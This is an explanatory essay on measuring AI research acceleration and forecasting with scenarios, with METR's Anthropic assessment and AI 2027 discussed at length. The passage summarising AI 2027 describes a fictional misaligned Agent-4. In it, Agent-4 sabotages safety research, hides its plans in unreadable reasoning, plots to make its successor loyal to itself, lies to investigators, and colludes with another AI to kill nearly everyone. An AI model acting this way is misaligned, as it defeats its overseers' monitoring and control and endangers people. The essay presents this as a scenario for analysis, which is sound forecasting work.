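Outsiders had very little evidence about this loop until November 5, 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR.

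METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team held this view.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally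 well, so the wider range better reflects what the benchmark data can establish.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make the 1.4 figure less reliable instead.

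METR said that unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks these models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The public models alone left that possibility open. Mowshowitz also notes that an earlier estimate without the unreleased models was about 1.7.

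METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs that it might soon.

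If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, its own contribution is a factor of 1.8 when the extra pace is divided additively, or 2^0.8 (about 1.74) when the doubling is divided multiplicatively. Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 1.7, and this estimate was the largest reason they moved their forecasts for SAR to 2027.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent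 a further speed-up over the next year, but this important finding is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

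Anthropic's own figures supported METR's estimate, however. In a document published in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR used it to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. This support is useful, but it comes from the same company and probably reflects some of the same data.

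### From a doubled pace to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their labor is only one of the inputs to progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

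The calculation starts by assuming that Anthropic's effective compute is growing twice as fast as before. Training compute is not growing any faster, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. If algorithms used to account for a share a of progress, and the overall pace has risen by a factor p, algorithmic gains must be coming faster by a factor of:

x = 1 + (p − 1)/a

When p is 2, x is 2.5 if algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra also gets about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

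Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so s is 0.5, and that compute for experiments has stayed on its old path. Labor then has to grow by a factor of x². For x between 2 and 3, AI's effect must be equivalent to multiplying researchers' labor by 4 to 9.

The table starts with a doubled pace, algorithms supplying two thirds of earlier progress, and s = 0.5, then changes one assumption at a time.

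| Change from the base case | How much faster algorithmic gains must come | Research labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Overall pace is up 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall pace is up 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 4.2 times |
| Overall pace is up 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | 3 times | 9 times |
| Labor's weight is 0.7 | 2.5 times | 3.7 times |
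| Labor's weight is 0.3 | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| Experiment compute is at twice its old trend | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend heavily on the weight they give to labor, which nobody has measured well. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff had reported a fourfold uplift, so doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold uplift. Redwood Research calculated that 5.3-fold would be enough, and thought that the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8-fold. If Anthropic's conversion were right, a doubled pace would require far more help from AI than its staff reported in October, and most of the speed-up would have to come from something other than that help.

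Cotra's last step accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The range of 4 to 9 is the labor uplift needed to double the pace at first, but faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the labor uplift might have to be about 10. Raising the figure from 6.3 to 10 amounts to assuming that new discoveries have become about a quarter harder to make than they would have been at the old pace. The required uplift would stay at 6.3 if they were no harder and rise to 25 if they were twice as hard.

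A tenfold uplift here means that every researcher gets ten days of work done per day, on every task from reading to debugging. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, since they would have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. A tenfold uplift is also different from AI doing 90% of the work. Redwood Research warns that people use "productivity uplift" for all three and for several other things, which makes reported figures hard to interpret.

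Cotra points out that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji, and their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight because people had hardly thought about their answers. The match also counts for less because reasonable inputs to Cotra's calculation give results from about 3 to more than 20.

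Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether s × f > d. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that f is much higher than he had thought, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labor for about two years' worth of progress on the index. He changed his view of the compute bottleneck only slightly. A doubled pace is evidence against the idea that extra labor is nearly useless without extra compute, but it does not show whether compute will cap the speed-up later. He thinks either outcome is still possible.

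Davidson also addresses skeptics who accept that progress is faster but doubt that AI supplied the labor. Unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster, they have to conclude that progress was easier to make than people had thought. Easier progress would strengthen a different part of the loop, so doubting AI's role in the past year is not by itself a reason to expect slower progress in the future.

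### Evidence for a smaller effect

Progress has sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted later results. Three showed clear signs of a speed-up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Across these three, two straight lines worked best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older ones. They first appeared in 2024, well before the period in which METR credits AI with most of the speed-up. A new training method can evidently change the pace of progress about as much as METR thinks AI has.

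The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It showed no speed-up. The test could easily have missed one, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers had also not been training models for this kind of task, which could also explain the result.

Epoch AI's more recent results give METR some support from outside Anthropic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. However, one model above a trend line is only weak evidence of how large a speed-up is, and it gives no evidence of what caused it.

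Benchmark tuning could make AECI rise faster than real ability. After the release of Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might optimize more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI uses. METR acknowledged that this kind of overfitting, or Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025, could have inflated its estimate. A company that was behind and then caught up would show a burst of progress even if the frontier advanced at a constant rate.

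The gain at Mythos Preview may also have been a one-time result of a much bigger training run. Todd noted in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. METR's later finding that training compute had not grown faster weakens this explanation but may not rule it out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. This exercise by a pseudonymous writer uses few data points and cannot overturn METR's analysis, but it shows that the published chart is also consistent with a smaller speed-up.

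Todd had also calculated that AI was not helping researchers enough to explain the jump. He used an estimate that AI was multiplying research labor by 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Redwood Research's formula gives the same result. In that formula, multiplying labor by 1.6 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.3, but a third of progress comes from training compute, which AI does not affect. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the whole of 2026. If METR is right, either AI's help grew enormously between spring and autumn or these estimates were too low.

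Surveys of researchers have not settled how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them were new to the tools, whereas Anthropic's staff generally are not. But survey answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a later survey of engineers and researchers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

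Output is somewhat better evidence than opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated from this figure that researchers would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else.

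Kwa's estimate stays within 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, AI must have sped up coding by far more than eight times, which freed researchers to spend time on everything else. If it substitutes well, the speed-up per hour of coding was smaller, and researchers spent more of their time coding.

The assumption that AI's code is as useful as a person's matters more. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they would not have bothered to write before. Kwa settled on about 2.5. Under Redwood Research's formula, labor gains of 2 to 2.8 imply that the overall pace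 of research in the spring was 1.3 to 1.5 times the old pace. That is lower than METR's figure for October, but it excludes help with work other than coding and several months of model improvements. Kwa thought data on how researchers divide their time would sharpen the estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how OpenAI's own researchers divide their time, along with their code, their experiments and an internal version of the ECI.

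The most serious doubt is about work whose results are hard to check. AECI measures tasks with clear answers, which companies also find easiest to train models on. Research taste is harder to train, since a group may not learn for months whether it chose the right question. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, the models designed no useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI speeds up coding but not this kind of judgment, people's judgment becomes the bottleneck, and further gains on AECI will add less and less research labor. In the equations, f would fall as AI improves, and a loop that is compounding today could stop doing so.

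### What forecasters expected from a speed-up

In 2025, a year before it had data from inside a company, METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical compute was unlikely, and that the most likely source of a speed-up was the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

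METR then asked how hypothetical test results would change their forecasts. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Their forecasts would have changed little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected that by 2027. They disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. The experts METR surveyed thought this would make a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

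METR's 2026 assessment found a doubling over about a year, but at one company and against a different baseline, so it does not settle the question. The two-year period has to start by the end of 2026 to finish before 2029. Progress has to average three times the old rate over those two years, so a slower first year would have to be followed by a much faster second one.

The groups disagreed most about how a speed-up would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The sample of 18 participants is too small for the exact figures to mean much, and the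 participants' written reasons are more informative. The experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up meant artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it had arrived, and expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects.

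## Writing a year-by-year scenario

A timeline predicts when AI will gain an ability but not what people will do once they have it, the point on which METR's experts and superforecasters disagreed most. A scenario covers both by telling a concrete, dated story of one possible future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It ends by 2030 in either human extinction or a world government under American control, depending on how a ten-person committee votes in October 2027.

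### The forerunner from 2021

Kokotajlo had tried the method four years earlier in a blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), written for a workshop on short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He wanted to avoid what most storytellers do, which is choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. The work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

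In the story, companies sell entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022. By 2023 the hype is intense, and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The hype fades in 2024 while the United States and China fight over chips with tariffs and export controls. In 2025 developers gain more from letting models run longer before they answer than from making them bigger, and AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. AI assistants do economically useful work in 2026, but AI propaganda has split the internet into hostile territories.

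Much of this was close, even though the post came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the later scenario, lists the main errors in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. The US restricted chip exports in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the story predicted. AI beat people at Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of propaganda never came. The story also had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election, but hardly anything else in it depended on who was president.

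Kokotajlo ended his published scenario at 2026 because he found the next part hard to write, a reason many readers missed. In his unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes over the world. His median for advanced AI was then about 2029, but he later noted that people who expected to wait more than 20 years for such AI had read the story and found it about right. Someone can agree with every year of a scenario without noticing what the scenario leads to. The accuracy of the early years was also weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view of 2027, because people with very different views of 2027 had expected much the same early years.

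### How the authors built AI 2027

The five authors also worked forward from the present, repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. This takes a lot of work, but it lets writers correct errors in early chapters that they discovered while writing later ones.

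They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors. In one recent session, according to its event page, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the players represent the US government, China, the press and public, and an AI company's leadership and safety team. They start in January 2028, when the company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee, and play forward month by month. Someone playing China will look for China's best move, whereas a lone author can easily make every character go along with the plot.

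Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of a similar game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Races between developers tended to destabilize the game's world, and players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. The sessions are decent evidence of how informed people behave under the designers' rules, but weaker evidence of how real governments would.

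More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. *AI 2027* gives numerical forecasts for specific dates throughout. For example, it forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026. OSWorld is a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

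The AI research multiplier is the number that matters most to the plot. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the leading company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the authors thought accounted for about half of all progress, with the rest coming from growing compute. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, so these multipliers are not directly comparable with METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled.

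AI 2027 describes its early chapters as better grounded than its later ones. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027 AI starts to speed up its own development, and those trends become much less useful for forecasting. By that autumn, the scenario relies on guesses about the plans of AI systems more capable than people, which the paper compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

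After finishing one ending, they wrote a second that branches off before it, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. This took several attempts. They had written the first ending without aiming for a particular result, but now they had to get from a bad situation to a good one. The hopeful ending is therefore closer to working backward from a chosen outcome, which Kokotajlo had set out to avoid, and that is a reason to trust it less as a forecast.

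### The story up to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research.

| Date in the story | Newest system at OpenBrain | Research multiplier | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | China starts to nationalize its AI research a few months later |
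| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps the model private, and China steals it in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI writes code better than any person and much faster |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI is better than any person at AI research |

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

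Agent-3, which monitors the newer Agent-4, notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when noise is added to its workings, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging that work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover more often than its tasks can explain. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation, and China's leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

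In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Amid public outrage, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The committee splits 6–4, and the story then follows two branches, one where the majority sides with the researchers and one where it sides with their opponents.

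### Racing and slowing down

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most of the US government. China, three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The President refuses because America is winning. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones full of robots and weapons. In 2029 they agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, but the agreement is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

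In the other ending, the committee first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and get the system shut down. The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To make up for the lost time, the President forces the other leading American companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Its researchers learn to train AI with the intended goals, superintelligence follows, and the United States and China reach a deal. By 2030 poverty and most geopolitical conflict are gone, but a small committee has controlled the most powerful AI, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives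 up that power.

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so the committee's choice delays it by only about four months. This delay is enough only because the safety research succeeds very quickly. The authors acknowledge that their technical assumptions are optimistic, and they do not recommend this path. They planned a separate scenario for their recommendations, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their July 2026 proposal calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

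### What a story adds to a distribution

Writing out each step of a forecast exposes its gaps. A forecaster can believe that AI will automate research in 2027 and that governments will intervene before anything terrible happens, without asking which officials would learn what, or when. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models private, so the public and most of the government are months behind, and the oversight committee has a say only after a leak. Anyone who finds this implausible would have to explain how else officials would find out.

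A scenario also has to be internally consistent. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. AI 2027 allocates 6% of OpenBrain's compute in June 2027 to running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and 25% to experiments. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to 15 million researchers at human speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because experiments hold it back. A forecaster who estimated the number of AI workers and the pace of research separately might not notice that one limits the other.

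The same exercise can test a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, suggests trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The group argues that many proposals run into difficulties as soon as someone tries this. For example, a rule might require a company to pause if its AI is proven to be misaligned. In the story, it is October 2027 and nobody can prove misalignment, several of the people who would have to decide run the company, and a rival is two months behind. The rule would need a lower standard of evidence, more independent decision-makers and some way to deal with the rival, which its supporters might not realize from reading its text alone.

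Dates and numbers also let people check the story as time passes, which is harder with a vague warning. However, the claims that can be checked first are the ones most people would have agreed on. The most informative claims are those that believers and skeptics disagreed about, such as how much AI would be speeding up research by the end of 2026.

### Why a detailed story is almost certainly wrong somewhere

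A scenario cannot show how likely it is. Suppose one makes twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all twenty are true is:

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

Each of the twenty claims is likely to be true, but the chance that all of them are is only about 1%. *AI 2027* makes far more than twenty claims, so the chance that events will match it in every detail is practically zero. But the same is true of any story of that length, including one in which AI progress stalls.

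The same twenty claims look much better if they don't all have to be true. On average 16 will be true, and there is an 80% chance that at least 15 will be. It then matters which ones fail. In the story, China copies Agent-2 in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. If it used some other method, the rest of the plot could stay the same.

Other details are harder to replace. Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, which lets Agent-4 hide its plans for so long. AI 2027 suggests substitutes that would have a similar effect, such as training AI to produce reasoning that merely looks harmless. But it also says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story becomes considerably more hopeful.

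A broad claim can be likely even when every detailed story that contains it is unlikely, because the chances of the stories add up. If a thousand different stories each have a 0.05% chance, and all of them include a close race between two countries, the race has at least a 50% chance. A good scenario can therefore be right about the pressures on a company or a government while being wrong about names, months and methods.

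The claims in a story are also rarely independent. If AI automates coding, it is more likely to automate research soon afterward, and a government is more likely to take an interest. Suppose the first of the twenty claims has an 80% chance of coming true, and each later one has a 95% chance if all the earlier ones come true. The whole story then has about a 30% chance. A writer who works forward estimates the chance of each claim given the earlier ones, since each period takes the previous ones as given.

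### The year in the title

Readers had some reason to take 2027 as a firm prediction. The authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, but at first they explained only in a footnote that the story showed their most likely year. They moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were still writing. Astral Codex Ten explains that they kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, roughly one that is faster than four out of five plausible futures.

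AI 2027 describes the progress of 2027 as "roughly our median guess", which seems to contradict this, but the phrase refers only to takeoff, the time AI needs to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. AI 2027 gives a median of about a year for that step and says it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, which means anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Alexander was describing the whole story, including its early start. Both descriptions can be accurate, but few readers could have worked that out from a title that names a single year.

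### Does vividness persuade beyond the evidence?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, objects that the scenario is vivid but not a proper forecast. According to the newsletter article *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, he compared it to a thriller and complained that it lacked the probabilities a serious forecast needs. The article adds that the scenario's graphs and technical appendices make speculation look rigorous. The article's own claims about what AI cannot do now look wrong, but the objection to vividness does not depend on them.

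Marcus also tried to estimate the story's probability by giving each of eight necessary conditions a 5% chance and multiplying them, which comes to about 0.000000004%. This treats the conditions as independent, which they clearly are not. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is about 1%, more than 200 million times higher. Marcus's calculation is a poor estimate of the danger, though 1% would still be low for a story that so many people treated as a prediction.

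A stronger objection is that vivid details make a story easier to picture and therefore easier to believe, even though each added detail makes the story less probable or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Alexander hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed, but a skilled writer can make an improbable future feel plausible too.

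AI 2027 was published with probability distributions for timelines and takeoff, even if most readers never opened the supplements. It argues that vague claims about the future are frustrating because nobody can hold the forecaster to them, and the project offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo had issued a similar challenge in 2021, inviting critics to produce a story from that year that was just as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test, since people who dismiss a scenario usually have an unwritten one of their own in which life goes on much as before. But the challenge tests forecasting skill, and it doesn't keep an official from giving a well-told story too much weight. Officials also need the probability distributions, and preferably more than one scenario.

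### Several futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote a set of scenarios. According to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, its staff started with 25 factors that could shape AI development, kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether any developer is at least a year ahead, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict dangerous models.

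Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. The staff discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They then wrote these year by year, with several stories sharing the same opening until some event separated them. Twenty experts commented, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The finished stories fall into five groups.

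| Group | Initial yearly growth in the largest training run | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | Progress stalls after a disappointing training run, or cyberattacks disrupt it |
| Big AI | 3 times | AI improves steadily, and a few private companies may come to dominate |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | A major AI incident slows development and opens the way to international limits |
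| Arms Race | 3.25 times | The US and China back rival projects, and one ending includes an invasion of Taiwan |
| Takeoff | 3.5 times | AI automates AI research and goes on to superintelligence |

A set like this makes readers less likely to mistake one future for the forecast. An official can see that a licensing system might work well in one group of scenarios and come too late in another. Outsiders can also see the choices behind the set and dispute them. For instance, CFG ruled out an arms race without automated research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a security priority until research was automated. But in *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalize its AI research when the multiplier is only 1.5. CFG presented its rule as a filter for unrealistic combinations, but the rule was also a debatable forecast of how governments behave.

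CFG considered giving each story a probability but decided against it because it wanted readers to take every possibility seriously. This avoids false precision, but decision-makers need probabilities and can't recover them by counting stories. CFG left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. It said it did so because misuse mattered more for policy, not because those futures were unlikely. Someone who treated the remaining stories as equally likely would therefore overestimate the danger from such models.

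Authors can also rewrite a scenario with one premise changed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, because by early 2026 no single company dominated the race. Comparing the two stories gives some idea of how much the original depended on OpenBrain's lead, and writing one variant takes far less work than writing ten.

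### Questions for a policymaker to ask

Someone who receives a scenario as an argument for pausing or accelerating could put these questions to its authors:

- Is the date your median, your most likely year or a deliberately fast case, and where is the full distribution?
- Where do the measured trends end and the guesses begin? In *AI 2027* that point is the end of 2026.
- Which three or four events does the ending depend on, and what happens if one of them fails? Ask for the replacement story, even if it is only a page long.
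- What should happen in the next six months if you are right that would surprise someone who thinks you are wrong?
- What does my own institution do in the story, and what did it know at the time? A government that reads about its own failure to act can still act differently, which would make the forecast wrong without making the warning foolish.
- Are you predicting these choices or recommending them?
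- How much time does the successful ending need, and what has to go right within it? Four months was enough in *AI 2027* only because the safety research worked.
- Has anyone who disagrees with you written a story in the same detail, and would the policy you want do any good in theirs?

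## Scoring forecasts and revising them

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now passed their target dates for people to check them. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance isn't wrong just because it didn't happen, so people have to judge probabilities over many forecasts. Anyone can check a dated scenario line by line, and the most useful thing to learn is how much earlier or later events are happening than it predicted.

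### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions. Here p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25.

For example, AI Digest asked survey respondents to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its own models in four areas by the end of 2025. OpenAI later dropped one area from its framework and raised its rating in the other three.

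| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 1 | 0.49 |
| Models acting on their own | 65% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

The median forecasts scored slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question. This is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because there were only three questions and one company's decisions settled all of them.

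The Brier score rewards people for reporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event has probability p but reports q, the score they should expect is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and remains even when the forecaster reports honestly.

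Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in skill. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same twenty events, and ten of them happen. Ann gave each event 50%. Ben gave 90% to ten events, nine of which happened, and 10% to the rest, one of which happened. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has a Brier score of 0.09 and Ann has 0.25, where lower is better, because he could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

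Timelines are hard to score this way because each milestone arrives only once. A scorer can break a timeline into yes-or-no questions, such as whether SAR will arrive by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2028, but a single event settles them all. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are even harder to score because they now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a government imposed a pause in response to one of these forecasts, nobody would learn whether its date had been right.

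### Measuring a scenario's pace

For a scenario, the AI Futures Project uses a pace multiplier:

pace = actual progress / predicted progress

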